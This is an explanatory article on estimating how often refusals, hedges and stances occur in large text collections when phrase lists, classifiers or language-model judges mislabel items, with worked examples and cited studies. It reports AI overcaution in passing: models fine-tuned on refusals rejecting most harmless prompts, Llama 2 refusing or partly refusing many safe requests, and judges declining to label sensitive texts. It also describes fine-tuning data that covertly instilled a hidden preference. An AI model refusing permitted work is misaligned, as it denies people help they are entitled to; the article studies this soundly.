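# Estimating how often refusals, hedges and stances occur in large text datasets when the classifier makes mistakes

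## Why counting flagged items gives the wrong rate

Prevalence estimation means estimating what share of a collection has some property when nobody can inspect every item. Epidemiologists do this when they want to know how common a disease is and have only an imperfect test. People who audit language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do it to find out how many of a model's responses are refusals, hedges (qualified or softened answers) or stances on disputed questions. The same questions apply to the documents that developers use to train a model.

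These collections can contain millions of texts, so the auditor uses a detector to label them. The detector may be a list of phrases such as "I can't help with that", a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a language-model judge, which is a general language model prompted to label texts. The detector flags some share of the texts, and auditors commonly report that share as the rate. This figure can be several times too high, and anyone who knows the detector's error rates can work out in advance whether it will be too high or too low.

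### Why the share matters

A reviewer who reads training examples one at a time may see nothing wrong with any single refusal of a dubious request, yet several thousand of them can change how readily a model refuses in general. In one configuration that *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on refusals of harmful political prompts raised its refusal rate on such prompts from 9.5% to 84.8%, as intended. But its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, also rose from 2% to 74%. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a milder case, in which researchers added extra pairs of toxic prompts and safe refusals to the fine-tuning data. Two of the three models then withstood more than 90% of attacks, but refusals of prompts that only seemed toxic rose above 20%. Researchers added the refusals deliberately in both experiments,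 and an ordinary dataset with a few percent of refusals may well have a much smaller effect. Still, it is hard to assess that effect without knowing whether refusals make up 5% of the dataset or 14%.

Reviewing items one by one can also miss what a dataset will teach a model. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 8,747 examples designed to carry a preference for Ronald Reagan, after people and language models had screened out anything that looked related to him. The model named Reagan as its favourite leader 9.4% of the time before training and 98.4% afterwards. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) had machine-learning researchers read examples from 64 datasets and predict a behaviour that training on each would induce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for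 guessing. A count of refusals or one-sided texts would also have missed the Reagan preference, because it captures only slant that is visible in individual texts, and no single example showed the preference.

### From error rates to the flagged share

Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 responses, of which 5,000 are refusals by the human standard the auditor has adopted. The true rate, or prevalence, written θ, is 5%. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of the refusals and correctly leaves 90% of the other responses unflagged.

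| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Other responses | 9,500 | 85,500 | 95,000 |
| All responses | 14,000 | 86,000 | 100,000 |

The basic error rates are all ratios of counts in this table. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 4,500 out of 5,000; machine-learning papers often call it recall or the true positive rate. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the detector leaves unflagged, 85,500 out of 95,000, and one minus the specificity is the false positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, 4,500 out of 14,000, or about 32%. The flagged share, p, is 14%. Reporting that 14% as the refusal rate is called classify and count.

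When non-refusals outnumber refusals nineteen to one, a detector that mislabels 10% of each group gives a refusal rate almost three times too high. It wrongly flags nineteen non-refusals for every refusal it misses.

The general formula takes one step. Every flagged item is either a true case that the detector caught or a non-case that it flagged by mistake. True cases make up a fraction θ of the dataset, and the detector flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. Non-cases make up the remaining 1 − θ, and it flags a fraction of them equal to one minus its specificity. Adding the two gives

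p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

In the example, the flagged share is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 0.14. If half the responses were refusals, the same detector would flag 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 of them, which matches the true share.

| True rate | Flagged share | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 8% |
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 20% | 26% | 69% |
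| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% | 99% |

Sensitivity and specificity are 90% in every row, but precision ranges from 0% to 99%. Precision measured on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to precision on another with a different true rate. As the top row shows, the classifier would flag 10% of the items in a dataset with no refusals.

The formula can be rearranged as p = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ, which is a straight line in θ. The line starts at the false positive rate and, for this detector, rises by only 0.8 points for each point of true rate. If the detector has the same error rates on two datasets, subtracting one flagged share from the other cancels the constant part, but the comparison is still distorted. For example, if one dataset has 10% refusals and the other has 5%, the flagged shares are 18% and 14%, so a halving looks like a drop of about a fifth.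 If the error rates differ between the datasets, the one with fewer refusals can even have the higher flagged share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that evaluation procedures differ in the size and direction of their bias, so some published improvements may come from judging errors and not from better models.

### When counting overstates and when it understates

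The error in the count, p − θ, equals the false positives minus the false negatives, each as a share of the whole dataset:

p − θ = (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ) − (1 − sensitivity) × θ

It is zero when the true rate is

θ = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

The crossing point is the false positive rate divided by the sum of the detector's two error rates. Counting overstates the true rate when it is below this point and understates it when it is above. If both error rates are 10%, the crossing point is 50%. Lee and colleagues give an example with unequal error rates, a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its crossing point is 0.3/0.4, or 75%, so this judge makes a model look better than it is if the model's true accuracy is below 75%, and worse if it is above.

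Counting flagged items often exaggerates rare behaviours, but with a cautious detector it can understate them. Suppose a detector catches only 60% of refusals and has a specificity of 99%. Its crossing point, the true rate at which the count is correct, is 0.01/0.41, or about 2.4%. On the dataset with 5% refusals, it flags 3,000 refusals and 950 other responses, which gives an estimate of just under 4%.

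Training can easily produce a cautious detector like this. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, points out that when positives are scarce, a learning algorithm that maximises accuracy on its training set will favour the negative class, so the resulting classifier undercounts positives. The auditor therefore needs both error rates to know even whether the count is too high or too low.

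### More data leaves the bias in place

In a large dataset, the flagged share can look precise even when it is wrong. Suppose the auditor runs the 90% detector on a random 50 of the 100,000 responses and it flags 7. The flagged share is 14%, and the usual 95% interval for sampling error runs from roughly 4% to 24%, which contains the true 5% but is too wide to be useful. With 1,000 responses and 140 flags, the interval shrinks to about 12% to 16% and no longer contains the true rate. If the detector reads all 100,000 responses, there is no sampling error, but the estimate is still 14% instead of 5%.

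Running the detector on more unlabelled text reduces the uncertainty about p but not the gap between p and θ, which depends only on θ and the two error rates. Lee and colleagues note that a language-model judge is cheap enough to run on extremely large sets, at which point the remaining uncertainty comes entirely from how well we know the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Only texts that people have labelled can reduce that uncertainty.

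An error of a given size matters more when the true rate is low. *From Classification to Quantification in Tweet Sentiment Analysis* (Gao and Sebastiani, 2016) compares an estimate of 10% where the truth is 1% with an estimate of 50% where the truth is 41%. Both are off by nine points, but the first is ten times the true rate. Refusals may well be rare in a general dataset, so an error of a few points can be larger than the true rate.

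### The best detector for single texts may give a worse count

Choosing the most accurate detector available helps, and a perfect detector would give a perfect count, but a more accurate detector can still give a worse count than a less accurate one. False positives and false negatives both lower accuracy, but they cancel each other in the count, so the error in the count depends only on the difference between their numbers.

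A classifier that makes fewer mistakes can give a less accurate count. In an example from Gao and Sebastiani, a classifier with 20 false positives and 20 false negatives gives exactly the right count, while one with 18 false positives and 20 false negatives is off by two. In the running example, suppose one detector misses 500 of the 5,000 refusals and wrongly flags 950 other responses. It makes 1,450 mistakes and gives a rate of 5.45%. A second detector misses 1,000 refusals and wrongly flags 1,000 other responses. It makes 2,000 mistakes but gives the true rate of 5%.

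The sloppier detector's errors balance only because the true rate is 5%, so its accurate count here is a poor reason to choose it. On a dataset with 20% refusals and the same sensitivity and specificity, it would report 16.8%, while the careful detector would report 18.8%. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) attributes perfect counts from imperfect classifiers to specific test conditions and treats counting flagged items as flawed in general. Forman rejects the related idea of tuning a detector's threshold during training until false positives equal false negatives, because that balance depends on the true rate in the new dataset, which is unknown.

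Forman's experiments show the effect in trained text classifiers, using 21 yes-or-no tasks and varying the share of positives in the test sets from 5% to 95%. In one example, a classifier trained on 100 positives and 100 negatives scored nearly 90% on the F-measure, a standard combination of precision and recall, but its counts were too high or too low whenever the test set departed from an even split. More training data did not make classify and count converge on the right answer. On test sets with 20% positives, the method did best when about 30% of the training examples were positive, so matching the training mix to the test mix would not have removed the error.

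Some researchers have tried to train classifiers to give correct raw counts. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, examined one such proposal mathematically and found that it can work in principle if the classifier's count is right on the training data and the true rate is the same, or nearly the same, in the new dataset. These conditions are severely restrictive. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, observe that if the new texts came from the same distribution as the labelled ones, one could skip the classifier and report the rate among the labelled texts.

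### Where the problem comes from

Epidemiologists worked on this problem long before it came up for chatbots. Tasche traces awareness of the need to track changing class shares back to at least Gart and Buck (1966). The standard reference, *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978), showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. It also gave the correction, which is essentially the formula for p solved for θ.

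Machine learning researchers took up the problem later and partly independently. Forman, then at Hewlett-Packard Labs, wanted to estimate quantities such as the number of news articles about terrorism each month, where the label of any one article hardly matters. In 2005 he named this task quantification to distinguish it from classification, and in 2008 he defined its aim as "to accurately estimate the test class distribution via machine learning" (quoted by Tasche). His adjusted count uses the same algebra as the epidemiologists' correction, and *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates* notes that others had derived it before him.

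A research field has since grown up around the task. Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani (2021), in *LeQua@CLEF2022*, describe its users as people who want to characterise a whole collection and have no interest in finding particular items in it. They also justify treating counting as a separate problem by citing the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that someone with limited information should solve the problem at hand directly, without first solving a more general one. Here the more general problem is labelling every text correctly, which estimating a rate does not require.

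Researchers have been slow to stop relying on raw counts. A 2016 competition on the sentiment of tweets included subtasks that asked only for class shares. Esuli and colleagues report that almost all entrants in those subtasks used classify and count and put their effort into the classifier. A decade later, Lee and colleagues still describe reporting the raw share of a language-model judge's verdicts as common practice.

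## Defining refusal, hedging and stance so that they can be counted

The running example assumes that 5,000 of the 100,000 responses are refusals, but different rules for what counts as a refusal would give a different number. Published rules differ on how to classify responses that answer half of a request, call the request impossible or ask for more detail. On one well-known test, a single such choice changes the refusal rate by more than twenty percentage points before any detector runs.

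### Why a model refuses

A model may decline because it should not do something, such as advise on shoplifting, or because it cannot, as when someone asks a text model to play a song. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) builds on this distinction with a scheme of 16 categories. Six cover things a model should not do: disobey the developer's instructions, break the law, spread hazardous information, infringe intellectual property, breach privacy, or produce explicit or offensive material. Eight cover things it cannot do. Four of these apply when the model lacks the required medium, lacks the skill, has no personal opinions to report, or is asked a question that rests on a false premise. The other four cover missing information, such as events after the model's training or details the user left out. The last two categories mark responses that are not refusals.

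The split matters because a dataset can have many refusals but hardly any that concern safety. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) labelled all 4.2 million examples in OpenOrca, a public fine-tuning dataset. Responses that withheld the requested content were most common in reading-comprehension tasks, where the passage sometimes lacks the answer.

The categories overlap. If someone asks a text-only model for a graphic image, the model both should not and cannot comply. Von Recum and colleagues concluded that such mixed cases are always possible and let annotators assign several categories, so the category counts add up to more than the number of refusals. Many refusals give no reason, so annotators have to guess it from the request. When four people labelled 501 refusals, they all agreed on a single category in 27% of cases and chose four or more different ones in 10%. The researchers deliberately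 picked unusual examples, so agreement on ordinary refusals is probably higher.

The researchers collected refusals in a way that works for sorting them into types but not for estimating how often they occur. They started with some refusals from a small part of several public datasets. They then turned every example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and searched for texts near the average of the known refusals. A language model checked the best candidates, and the researchers added the confirmed refusals to the collection and searched again. This produced 8,650 refusals of many kinds. But the collection contains almost nothing else, and nobody knows how many refusals the search missed because their wording differed from the starting examples. The researchers note that an unbiased breakdown would require many annotators to label a large random sample,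 which they considered infeasible.

### Hard cases

Some responses refuse without saying so. For example, a model asked for a cruel joke may write a kind one instead. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, judge a response by what it delivers rather than what it announces, so they would count the kind joke as non-compliance. Von Recum and colleagues regard responses that fail to do the task without openly declining as malfunctions and leave them out. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, label indirect refusals separately, so readers can compute the refusal rate with or without them.

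How partial compliance is counted can matter even more. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave models 250 harmless prompts and read every response themselves. Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of them and partially refused another 21.6%, for example by declining to discuss "killing" time at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass it. Its refusal rate is therefore 38% or 59.6%, depending on whether partial refusals count. Studies also classify disclaimers differently. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) labels an answer with an ethical disclaimer a "partial refusal" in its annotation guideline, while Glass and Miron label it compliance.

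Partial answers may also be replacing refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to help as far as it safely can, which moved the model from outright refusals towards redirections and partial answers. A yes/no count of refusals could therefore fall even when users still do not get what they asked for.

Researchers also disagree about whether requests for clarification and reports that a task is impossible count as refusals. If a user asks for the nearest restaurant and the model asks where the user is, von Recum and colleagues code the reply as a refusal for missing context, although many people would call it helpful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) also treats clarification as a form of refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) does not count a response that calls the request impossible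 as a refusal. Glass and Miron count "the passage does not say" as noncompliance, unless the prompt offered "not enough information" as an answer option. This rule probably accounts for much of their noncompliance rate. A second language-model judge with the same instructions agreed with only 19.5% of a sample of their firmest noncompliance labels, mainly because it labeled such replies compliant.

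Suppose a tenant asks a model to summarise a lease and say whether leaving early is allowed. The model replies, "I can't give legal advice. The lease runs until June and requires two months' notice. A solicitor could tell you whether you can leave sooner." If the summary is the core of the request, the reply is compliance under Glass and Miron's rules, because it declines one part but delivers the substance. Under the rules of Röttger and colleagues, it is a partial refusal. If 2,000 of the 95,000 other responses in the running example are like this, an auditor who counts partial refusals reports 7% instead of 5%, and each figure is correct under its own definition.

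It helps to write such rules down before labelling starts and to try them on real examples. Li and colleagues revised theirs after each of three pilot rounds of 20 to 25 responses. The rules also need to cover empty responses, which Glass and Miron count as noncompliance. In about 2% of the cases that Li and colleagues collected, a safety filter blocked the request, so there was no response to label.

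### What counts as a hedge

Hedges are harder to define because the same words do different jobs. The linguist George Lakoff, whose 1973 work *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) takes as its starting point, described hedges as making a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) similarly defines hedging language as words that soften a statement, such as "somewhat". But "somewhat expensive" expresses no doubt about the price. An auditor who wants to count doubt about claims has to set aside several lookalikes:

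- **Politeness:** "I don't think I can help with that" softens a refusal.
- **Disclaimers:** "This is not medical advice" limits responsibility and leaves the claim as firm as before.
- **Quoted doubt:** "The minister said the figures might be wrong" reports someone else's uncertainty.

Word lists differ in what they count as a hedge. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a short list of words that usually express doubt, such as "perhaps", "might" and "unclear". It ignores a match if any of the three preceding tokens (words or word fragments) is a negation, so it also discards "not likely", which is arguably still a hedge. It keeps quoted text because quotations were rare in its data, which would not be true of news articles. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) uses a list of 70 phrases that includes "somewhat" and "reportedly", so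 it mixes doubt with softening and hearsay. Neither list separates genuine uncertainty from performed hesitancy, a limitation that *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) observes in earlier work.

The count also depends on the unit. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a prompt to have a model list every hedge in a sentence. One example in the prompt contains "based on the available information", "probably" and "I am not too sure", so it counts as three hedges or one hedged sentence. Another example lists "I know for a fact", so a raw count of the extracted phrases would include expressions of confidence as well as doubt.

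Counting responses that contain at least one hedge makes long responses look more uncertain. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing a hedge, about 23% of five-sentence responses will contain one, compared with 64% of twenty-sentence responses. A model whose responses grew from five sentences to twenty would appear to hedge almost three times as often, even if its rate of hedging per sentence stayed the same.

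### What counts as a stance

A stance needs a target, because a text can favour free trade and oppose a particular trade agreement. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) uses eight policy targets, such as restrictive migration policy, and labels documents as supporting, opposing or neutral towards each. Its classifier also records whether the document discusses the issue. Without that label, "neutral" would cover both a balanced article on migration and a document that doesn't discuss migration.

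Suppose 40 of 1,000 documents discuss migration, of which 20 support restrictions, 10 oppose them and 10 take no side. Support is then 2% of all documents, 50% of those that discuss the issue and 67% of those that take a side. All three are reasonable figures, but a reader needs to know which one the auditor is reporting.

A definition of stance needs a rule for quotations. Ceron and colleagues instruct their classifier to label a text by its overall position, or as neutral if conflicting positions balance. That covers a report that quotes both sides, but how to label an article that quotes only one minister without comment is still a matter of judgement. An auditor of a model's answers would normally exclude quoted views, since quoting an opinion is different from holding it. There is a case for counting them in training documents, because the model is trained on the argument whoever makes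 it.

### Choosing the denominator

Even when every label is settled, the rate depends on what the auditor divides by. Glass and Miron report that noncompliant responses in OpenOrca average 216 characters and compliant ones 504. The table applies those lengths, and some invented groupings, to the running example.

| Unit | Assumption | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 5,000 refusals among 100,000 responses | 5% |
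| Character of text | Refusals average 216 characters, other responses 504 | 2.2% |
| Conversation | 20,000 conversations of five responses, with at most one refusal in each | 25% |
| Conversation | The same, but refusals fill whole conversations | 5% |
| View | Training shows 10,000 of the responses, including 1,000 refusals, four times and the rest once | 6.2% |

Someone estimating how much of a model's training text consists of refusals should weight each text by its length, ideally in tokens, and by how often training repeats it. Someone estimating how many users run into a refusal should count conversations.

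Refusal rates also depend on the choice of prompts. Li and colleagues found that 16 models complied with only 21% of the harmful requests they were given, but this is weak evidence of how often the same models refuse in ordinary use.

### How far people agree

Once the rules are written, people still have to apply them, and they will not always agree. The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, written κ, which allows for agreement by chance:

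κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's κ is 1 when two people's labels agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. Suppose two people label 1,000 responses and each marks 50 as refusals, but only 25 responses are marked by both. They agree on 950 responses, or 95%. If each had marked 5% at random, they would still be expected to agree on 90.5%, because both would leave most responses unmarked, so κ is only 0.47. If refusals made up half the sample, the same 95% agreement would give a κ of 0.90.

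A κ from a sample rich in refusals can therefore make the labels look more reliable than they are across the whole dataset. Glass and Miron report a κ of 0.93 between two people on a sample where about half the responses were noncompliant. Between their judge's firmest labels and human labels, κ was 0.84 on the sample. It fell to 0.44 when they reweighted the sample to match the whole dataset, even though raw agreement rose from 92% to 97%.

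People agree well on plain refusals and much less on borderline ones. In the selective-refusal study, two annotators reached a κ of 0.84 overall, with 97% agreement on refusals but only 49% on partial refusals. Three annotators in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reached 0.70 on a version of kappa for several people. For stances, Ceron and colleagues report values from 0.48 on restrictive financial policy to 0.89 on environmental protection. In Li and colleagues' study, two authors worked out the rules together and then agreed perfectly on whether 100 responses complied. Such agreement shows that people applied a definition consistently, as Glass and Miron say of their own result, but someone else might still reject the definition.

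The "true" rate θ is therefore the rate these annotators would report if they applied these rules to every item. If one careful annotator would mark 4% of the dataset and another 6%, correcting for detector errors cannot determine which is right. A confidence interval narrower than that gap is easy to misread.

Auditors usually turn several opinions into one label by majority vote. Von Recum and colleagues generalize this rule with a threshold τ, counting a response as a refusal if at least that share of annotators call it one. Suppose three people label 1,000 responses, and 30 get three refusal votes, 20 get two and 40 get one. The refusal rate is 3% if the auditor requires unanimity, 5% by majority and 9% if one vote is enough. The rate also depends on the threshold when the votes come from repeated runs of a language-model judge. Glass and Miron's five runs agreed in flagging 1.28% of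 OpenOrca, but at least one run flagged 5.25%.

An "ambiguous" class keeps this disagreement visible as long as the ambiguous items stay in the denominator. Dropping them can bias the rate, because they may not resemble the rest. The judge's runs disagreed on some OpenOrca responses, and when people labelled a sample of these, they called most of them noncompliant, including 55% of those that only one run had flagged. In the example with three annotators, the auditor could report 3% clear refusals and another 6% disputed, so that readers can see how much a stricter or looser definition would change the rate.

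## How often phrase lists, trained classifiers and language-model judges err

People can apply a definition of refusal to a few hundred responses, but labelling a whole dataset requires a detector. Phrase lists, trained classifiers and language-model judges make different mistakes. This section starts with refusals because researchers have run all three kinds of detector on the same human-labelled responses.

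### How each kind of detector works

A phrase list is a set of strings, and a program flags any response that contains one of them. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, used a list that included "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", but also "I don't" and "an AI language model". Broad strings cause false alarms: "I don't" occurs in "I don't see a problem with your code", and "I'm sorry" in condolences. A narrower list misses refusals such as "Let's talk about something else." Searching the whole response rather than only the opening sentence makes accidental matches more likely, especially in long answers. A list typed with straight apostrophes will miss "can't" when the response has a curly one.

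A trained classifier converts a text into numbers, computes a score from them and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Ready-made refusal classifiers are free to download. But Goh, Khoo and colleagues, who test chatbots for the Singapore government, warn in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) that these classifiers were trained on generic data and may not detect the way a particular application refuses.

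A language-model judge works from the definition in its prompt. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite social media posts and used a judge to find the refusals. They instructed the judge not to count an output as a refusal if it could itself be a post, however much it moralised. They found that the judge did better than keywords. Goh and colleagues preferred judges for two chatbots that responded in very different ways.

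Judges cost more to run, and Si and colleagues point out that a judge may refuse to label a text that looks harmful. Dropping these unlabeled texts could bias the estimated refusal rate, since refusals are probably more common on sensitive subjects.

Some detectors combine the last two approaches. Developers take a language model and train it further on labelled refusals, which gives a fine-tuned judge.

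### Three detectors on the same 200 responses

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of detecting refusals: a list of 31 phrases, a fine-tuned judge from the refusal benchmark SORRY-Bench, and GPT-4o prompted without examples. The test set was 200 responses from 32 models to requests for toxin proteins. Two people labelled every response, agreed on 90.5% of them and settled the rest by discussion, which gave 94 refusals and 106 other responses.

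| Detector | Refusals found (of 94) | False alarms (of 106) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 53 | 4 | 56.4% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| Fine-tuned judge | 87 | 13 | 92.6% | 87.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 2 | 89.4% | 98.1% | 94.0% |

The phrase list missed 41 refusals, mostly because the models worded them indirectly. The fine-tuned judge found nearly all of them but produced more than three times as many false alarms. GPT-4o did best overall, and since it dates from 2024, current models may well do better.

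### Why the less accurate detector can count better

Refusals made up 47% of that test set, compared with 5% in the running example. The next table applies the measured error rates to both.

| Detector | Flagged share if 5% are refusals | Flagged share if 47% are refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 6.4% | 28.5% |
| Fine-tuned judge | 16.3% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 6.3% | 43% |

When the true rate is 47%, the fine-tuned judge's estimate is three percentage points too high and the phrase list's is more than eighteen points too low. When the true rate is 5%, the phrase list is off by less than a point and a half, but the judge's estimate is more than three times the true rate.

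The ranking reverses because the true rate determines which kind of mistake matters more. In the running example, the phrase list finds about 2,800 refusals and wrongly flags about 3,600 other responses. The fine-tuned judge finds about 4,600 refusals but wrongly flags about 11,700 other responses. Its higher sensitivity helps with only the 5,000 refusals, while its higher false positive rate applies to the 95,000 other responses. In the test set, which has nearly equal numbers of refusals and other responses, the list's 41 misses far outnumber its 4 false positives, while the judge's 7 misses cancel about half of its 13 false positives. The two counts are equally far off when about 24% of responses are refusals, and the phrase list's count is closer when the rate is lower.

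Which detector is more accurate depends on how common refusals are in the dataset. If 5% of responses were refusals, the phrase list would label about 94% of responses correctly and the fine-tuned judge 88%. The judge is more accurate only when refusals exceed about 19% of the dataset. An auditor who relies on accuracy from a balanced test set can therefore choose the less accurate detector for a dataset where refusals are rare.

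When the true refusal rate is 5%, the phrase list and GPT-4o give almost the same count, but the list does so partly by luck, because its many misses offset many of its false alarms. About 44% of the responses it flags are refusals, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. If the true rate doubled to 10%, the share of responses flagged by the list would rise by only 2.6 points, compared with 4.4 for GPT-4o.

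Si and colleagues followed their string matching with human review, which removes false alarms. But if people review only the responses the list flagged, they never see the refusals it missed. With the phrase list above, even perfect reviewers would then report a refusal rate of 2.8% instead of 5%.

These flagged shares are uncertain. The phrase list's four false alarms among 106 responses are compatible with a false positive rate from about 1.5% to 9%. That range alone would put the list's flagged share in the running example between roughly 4% and 12%. The fine-tuned judge's false positive rate could be anywhere from 7% to 20%. The calculation also assumes that the detectors err as often on ordinary responses as on answers about toxins, but error rates often change between datasets. An auditor who knows the error rates for the dataset being audited can correct all three counts.

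### Disputed responses

A detector's measured accuracy also depends on the human labels in the test set. In the study by Joad and colleagues, three of the researchers labelled responses to all 450 prompts in XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts with unsafe ones that look similar. All three agreed on 401 responses. On those, the fine-tuned classifier WildGuard matched the human label 96.3% of the time, and string matching did so 90.0% of the time.

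When Joad and colleagues included the disputed responses and used the majority label, WildGuard's agreement fell to 89.5%. The two figures imply that WildGuard matched the majority on only about a third of the disputed responses. An auditor has to include such cases when working with a real dataset, so the lower figure is the better guide.

Some of these apparent errors come from different definitions of refusal. In one disputed case, a user asks where to take a friend for dinner, the model asks what food the friend likes, and WildGuard labels the response a refusal. Across the whole set, its labels matched one annotator's 95% of the time and the other two's 88% and 90% of the time, so they may reflect a broader definition that one annotator shared. For an auditor who doesn't count clarifying questions as refusals, every such label is a false positive.

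WildGuard's agreement figures also lump false alarms and misses together, so they don't show whether its count would be too high or too low.

### Hedge detectors

Word lists for hedges work like phrase lists for refusals, but their entries are everyday words with several meanings. "May" can express doubt, give permission or name a month. "Appears" expresses doubt in "the figure appears wrong" but not in "her name appears twice". Longer lists find more hedges but also produce more of these false positives.

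Negation rules also cause errors. The rule in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* discards a hedge word if a negation appears in the three tokens before it. It would correctly discard "possibly" in "not possibly", but it would also discard "might" in "No, it might rain", which is a hedge. In "I don't believe the results are possibly wrong", it would miss the negation because "don't" is more than three tokens before "possibly".

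The same study uses its matches to calculate a score, which is the number of confidence words (such as "clearly") minus the number of uncertainty words (such as "perhaps") per 100 words. A 200-word explanation with one "clearly" and five uncertainty words scores −2. Dividing by length makes short and long texts comparable. The score suits the study, which checks whether explanations become more tentative after a change to the input. It is less useful for estimating how many texts hedge, because a text with four words of each kind scores zero, the same as a text with none.

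Trained hedge detectors can use the surrounding words to tell these meanings apart. Their best-known early test was a 2010 competition, which Farkas, Vincze and colleagues describe in *The CoNLL-2010 Shared Task*. Teams trained detectors to find sentences containing uncertain statements in biology papers and Wikipedia articles, using examples from each. The best system on biology papers had a precision of 85.0% and a sensitivity of 87.7%. The best on Wikipedia had a precision of 72.0% and a sensitivity of 51.7%. Scientists hedge in fairly standard ways ("these results suggest"), while the Wikipedia task included vague attributions such as "some people say", which take many more forms.

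These figures also show how far off the counts were. The number of correctly flagged sentences equals the flagged total times precision, and also the true total times sensitivity, so

flagged share / true rate = sensitivity / precision

For biology the ratio is 1.03, so counting flagged sentences would overstate the rate by about 3%. For Wikipedia it is 0.72, so counting them would understate it by 28%. The formula is convenient when a paper reports precision and sensitivity but not specificity. It holds only for the test set on which they were measured, because precision changes with the true rate.

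Current language models are much better at reading text than the systems of 2010, so we can infer little from the competition about how well they would detect hedges. But the gap between the results of its two halves is a good reason to test a detector on the kind of text it will be used on.

### Stance detectors

Tsirtsis and colleagues built a stance classifier from five embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of texts that people had labelled "in favour", and did the same for "against". The classifier gives a new text the stance whose average is closer. It chose the right side for 90.1% of sentences in a collection of arguments and 86.6% of posts in a Twitter collection. Accuracy ranged from 82% on feminism to 93% on cloning.

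Those figures are for a classifier that must choose between two sides, so it would assign a side even to a text that merely mentions the topic. In a general dataset where most documents take no position, that could produce far more false stances than the accuracy figures suggest. Accuracy can also hide errors on the less common side. On climate change, the classifier was right 92% of the time, but its average F-measure across the two sides was only 0.80, a gap that can arise when one side is rare and the classifier often misclassifies it.

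If a judge can label a claim neutral, its prompt has to define what counts as neutral. To label claims about abortion, Tsirtsis and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 fifteen examples, five each of "for", "against" and "neutral". One "for" example states that a review found a fetus unlikely to feel pain until after the sixth month. One "neutral" example states that there is significant debate about when a fetus can feel pain. Under these rules, a factual claim counts as a stance if it helps one side, so the judge would report more stances than one that looks only for explicit opinions.

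*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measures how often a language-model judge agrees with human raters on a related task. GPT-4.1-mini classified free-form advice about personal conflicts by whom the advice blamed: the narrator, the other party, both, neither, or no verdict. On 59 responses, it agreed with one human rater 47.5% of the time and with the other 55.9%. The raters agreed with each other 67.8% of the time. The sample deliberately included extra ambiguous cases, so these figures are probably lower than they would be for typical responses.

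The judge agreed with the human raters much more closely on the simpler question of whether the advice blamed the narrator, with κ between 0.79 and 0.90. Merging categories can therefore make an auditor's estimated rate much more reliable, if the question allows it.

GPT-4.1-mini's largest error was to miss stances. It chose "no verdict" for 40% of the responses, compared with 15% to 19% for the human raters. The researchers suspect that it treated hedged advice as taking no position. If so, an auditor could conclude that a model had become more neutral when it was only expressing the same opinions more tentatively.

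### Systematic errors of language-model judges

Random false positives and false negatives partly cancel in a count, but mistakes that depend on some feature of the text do not. These mistakes are especially harmful when comparing datasets, because one dataset may have more of that feature than another.

The wording and layout of the prompt can cause such shifts. In the moral judgement study, four models judged conflicts from a Reddit forum under several prompts. Some prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, some asked for the explanation first, and some put the instructions in the system message, a separate field for standing instructions. Verdicts under these structured prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Another prompt gave the story with no instructions. Across all the prompt changes, 1,715 verdicts switched from blaming the narrator to clearing them and only 395 switched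 the other way, so most of these switches moved the overall share in the same direction.

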